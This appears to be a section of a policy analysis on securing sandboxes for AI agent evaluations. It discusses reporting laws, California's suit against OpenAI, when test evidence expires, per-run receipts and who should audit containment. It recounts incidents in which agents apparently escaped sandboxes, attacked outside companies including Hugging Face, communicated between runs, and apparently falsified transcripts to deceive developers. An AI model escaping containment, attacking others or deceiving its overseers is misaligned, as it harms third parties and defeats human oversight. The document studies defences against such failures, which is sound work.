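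Before restarting agents after an incident, developers should validate their monitors, logging, outbound lists and shutdown mechanisms, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These steps might not have prevented OpenAI's mistake in July. The three failed connections through the rebuilt package store could have been taken as proof that containment worked, although they were little evidence of whether the store would withstand a day of determined attack.

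British policy is at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) covers the institute's own testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the institute tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its evaluations. On 12 October it followed with a post on the technical practices that developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. The Australian government has published guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

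### Duties to report and duties to show evidence

The law requires developers to describe and report much more than it requires them to prove. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company chooses the method and the standard of proof. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these can omit the underlying test results.

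SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the kinds of incident listed in the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An escape that only exposed data would qualify if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI might qualify, but Anthropic's open path probably would not, although real companies were attacked through it.

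New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring evidence. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, including the evaluations behind that conclusion. They also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's security measures include sandboxes to stop models from copying out their own weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

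However, the code exists to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Act's duties for these models apply to those on the European market. The Act may therefore not cover a research prototype that a company never intends to release. OpenAI's July account describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as such a prototype. Rules that take effect at release do not cover the stage when developers switch safeguards off and depend most on the sandbox.

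### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, claims that could apply to almost any business and don't require a law about containment. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, the attack was foreseeable, and adequate safeguards would have had to match what OpenAI already knew its models could do.

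The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight while breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. If a court accepts that argument, developers may need to have evidence that their sandboxes are secure before they say so. They might respond by gathering better evidence or by making vaguer promises.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many runs the figure covers and what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents.

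OpenAI said in a statement quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. No court has ruled on the allegations.

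Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report traces the discovery to its own alert on 19 July. Dated monitoring logs that OpenAI could not have edited afterwards would settle the order of events.

### When evidence expires

A test result, like a count of clean runs, stops being valid when something it depended on changes. Developers should therefore decide in advance which changes require them to pause the affected runs until someone repeats the relevant checks.

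| Change | Evidence it can invalidate | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Escape tests, attack scores, behaviour tests and the count of clean runs | Have the new model attack the boundary under supervision |
| New tool | The analysis of what a run can do with its permissions | Try to misuse the tool, alone and together with the existing ones |
| New shared service, or a new function in an old one | Network and separation results for every configuration that can contact it | Attack the service from inside a run, and try to pass a harmless mark to another run |
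| Software update | Tests and proofs of the earlier version | Repeat the connection tests, and attack the updated part |
| Disclosed flaw | Any argument that relied on the affected component | Find the configurations that contain it, patch them and test the patch |

During training, the weights change too often for anyone to repeat an escape test after every update. A developer could instead repeat it whenever the model's score on a hacking benchmark rises by a set amount, and at fixed points in between in case the benchmark misses something.

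A disclosed flaw needs the fastest response because no change in the developer's own system prompts one. If somebody publishes a flaw on Friday evening and the cluster's staff patch it 60 hours later, the cluster will have done about 410,000 runs in between. The developer should pause high-risk runs as soon as it learns that their configuration contains the flaw, then patch and test.

These triggers only work for changes that somebody notices. Suppose each of the cluster's configurations undergoes an unrecorded change once every ten months on average, at random times. The chance that a test result still describes its configuration after t months is

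e^(−t/10).

The chance that a result is still valid is about 90% after one month, 55% after six and 30% after a year. A month after testing all 50 configurations, the developer should expect about five results to be out of date, without knowing which. It therefore needs to repeat quick checks often, even when the change log is empty. Under the EU code, companies generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. At this rate of unrecorded change, nearly half of the cluster's results would be out of date by then.

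### The record each run should leave

Sometimes a developer learns months later that a check was wrong and has to work out which runs it affected. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every evaluation run should leave a dated "receipt". It would record the version of the test environment, the network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the infrastructure, and where the evidence is kept. For the invented cluster, the receipt should also include the version of the package store, the credentials issued, and whether the monitor was running.

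The phrase "in effect" matters most because a record of the intended settings for Anthropic's hacking tests would have shown no internet access, even for the runs that had it. The receipt has to include the result of a connection attempt made at the start of the run. With those results, Anthropic could have looked up the runs with internet access instead of asking an AI agent to find them, and it would not have missed the January incident in its first review.

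Suppose the developer of the cluster discovers, after 84 days and about 14 million runs, that one configuration had an open path. Receipts narrow the search to the 280,000 runs in that configuration, or fewer if they show when the path opened. Without receipts, the developer would have to search all 14 million runs or guess which ones were affected.

The 84 days are realistic. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) cites delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before discovery or notice. If a developer deletes its logs after 90 days and takes four months to discover an open path, it has lost a month of evidence, or about 100,000 runs in an average configuration. A two-kilobyte receipt for every run would take about 10 gigabytes a month, so the developer could keep receipts for years even if it must delete full transcripts sooner.

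Investigators also can't answer every question from logs. The US guidance recommends preserving model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them. Anthropic, for example, needed the weights to rerun its research model from points in an old transcript.

Contracts can determine whether any of this reaches the people affected. According to the SC Media commentary, evaluators should notify customers of any serious defect in an environment their runs used, even if it was found during another customer's test. Customers should also have a right to ask which of their past runs used the faulty configuration. Such clauses would have been useful in 2026, when several developers bought tests from the same company.

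### Who should check the evidence?

Developers can examine their own sandboxes, hire an evaluator or invite a government institute. Each option has a different weakness.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Security risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything, including source code and unreleased models | Low, since their employer wants the results | Little, because the model stays where it is |
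| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the contract provides | Partial, since the developer chooses and pays it | Another sandbox to secure, and errors that several customers may share |
| Government tester | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | No payment from the developer, but no power to insist | Another sandbox to secure |

Developers know their own systems best, but OpenAI's decisions in June and July showed that people running an evaluation can easily accept a reassuring reading of the evidence. An outside evaluator brings specialist skill and some distance, but it can also become a shared cause of failure for several developers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links the evaluator Irregular to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Google's incident came through the same firm. Irregular's tests with four customers' models were not four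 independent checks of its sandbox.

Government testers depend on a developer's cooperation, though not on its fees. OpenAI calls its agreements with the US and UK institutes voluntary. According to a report carried by ITPro, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Public bodies can also misjudge a sandbox, as AISI's own incident in July showed.

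Giving outsiders more access helps them find real weaknesses and avoid false alarms, but copying a dangerous model into another organisation's sandbox gives it a second place from which it could escape. Outsiders checking containment can often avoid this risk by working inside the developer's systems. METR and Redwood Research did so at OpenAI's offices, and Anthropic has agreed to let specialists from the consultancy Accenture work inside the company to monitor its development practices. But auditors need to choose what they examine, which METR and Redwood could not fully do.

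Auditors should also choose sample sizes to suit the fault they are looking for. If three of the cluster's 50 configurations have an open path and an auditor tests ten at random, the chance of finding at least one is only about 50%. Connection tests take little enough time and computing power to run on all 50, preferably with the auditor's own program. Supervised escape attempts take more of both, so the auditor can run those on a sample, concentrating on the configurations that run hacking tests.

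### What the rules leave uncovered

No law discussed here sets a standard of proof for any of the cluster's six sub-claims. Developers' own rules and the US guidance cover more, though unevenly:

| Sub-claim | Where a voluntary rule applies | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | Anthropic requires supervised escape attempts, and OpenAI requires virtual machines and attacks them | How long and how strong the attack must be |
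| Network | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies all restrict connections | How to test the connections that remain |
| Credentials | Anthropic keeps API keys outside the sandbox, and the agencies limit access to what the task needs | Proof that each credential fails outside its task |
| Shared services | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces them | How often to attack them, and whether a failed test must stop every run that uses them |
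| Separation between runs | OpenAI tests it, and the agencies recommend it | Anthropic's rules for evaluators do not mention it |
| Detection and shutdown | All three call for monitoring and a way to stop runs | The share of staged escapes that the monitor must catch in time |

Separation between runs gets the least coverage, even though communication between agents made the July attack possible. An evaluator could follow all of Anthropic's published practices without checking whether two sandboxes can exchange messages. Anthropic could close that gap by adding that test to the list.

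The missing pass marks are harder to set. None of these rules limits how many failures a developer may tolerate, so a developer could comply whether it expects an escape every year or every week.
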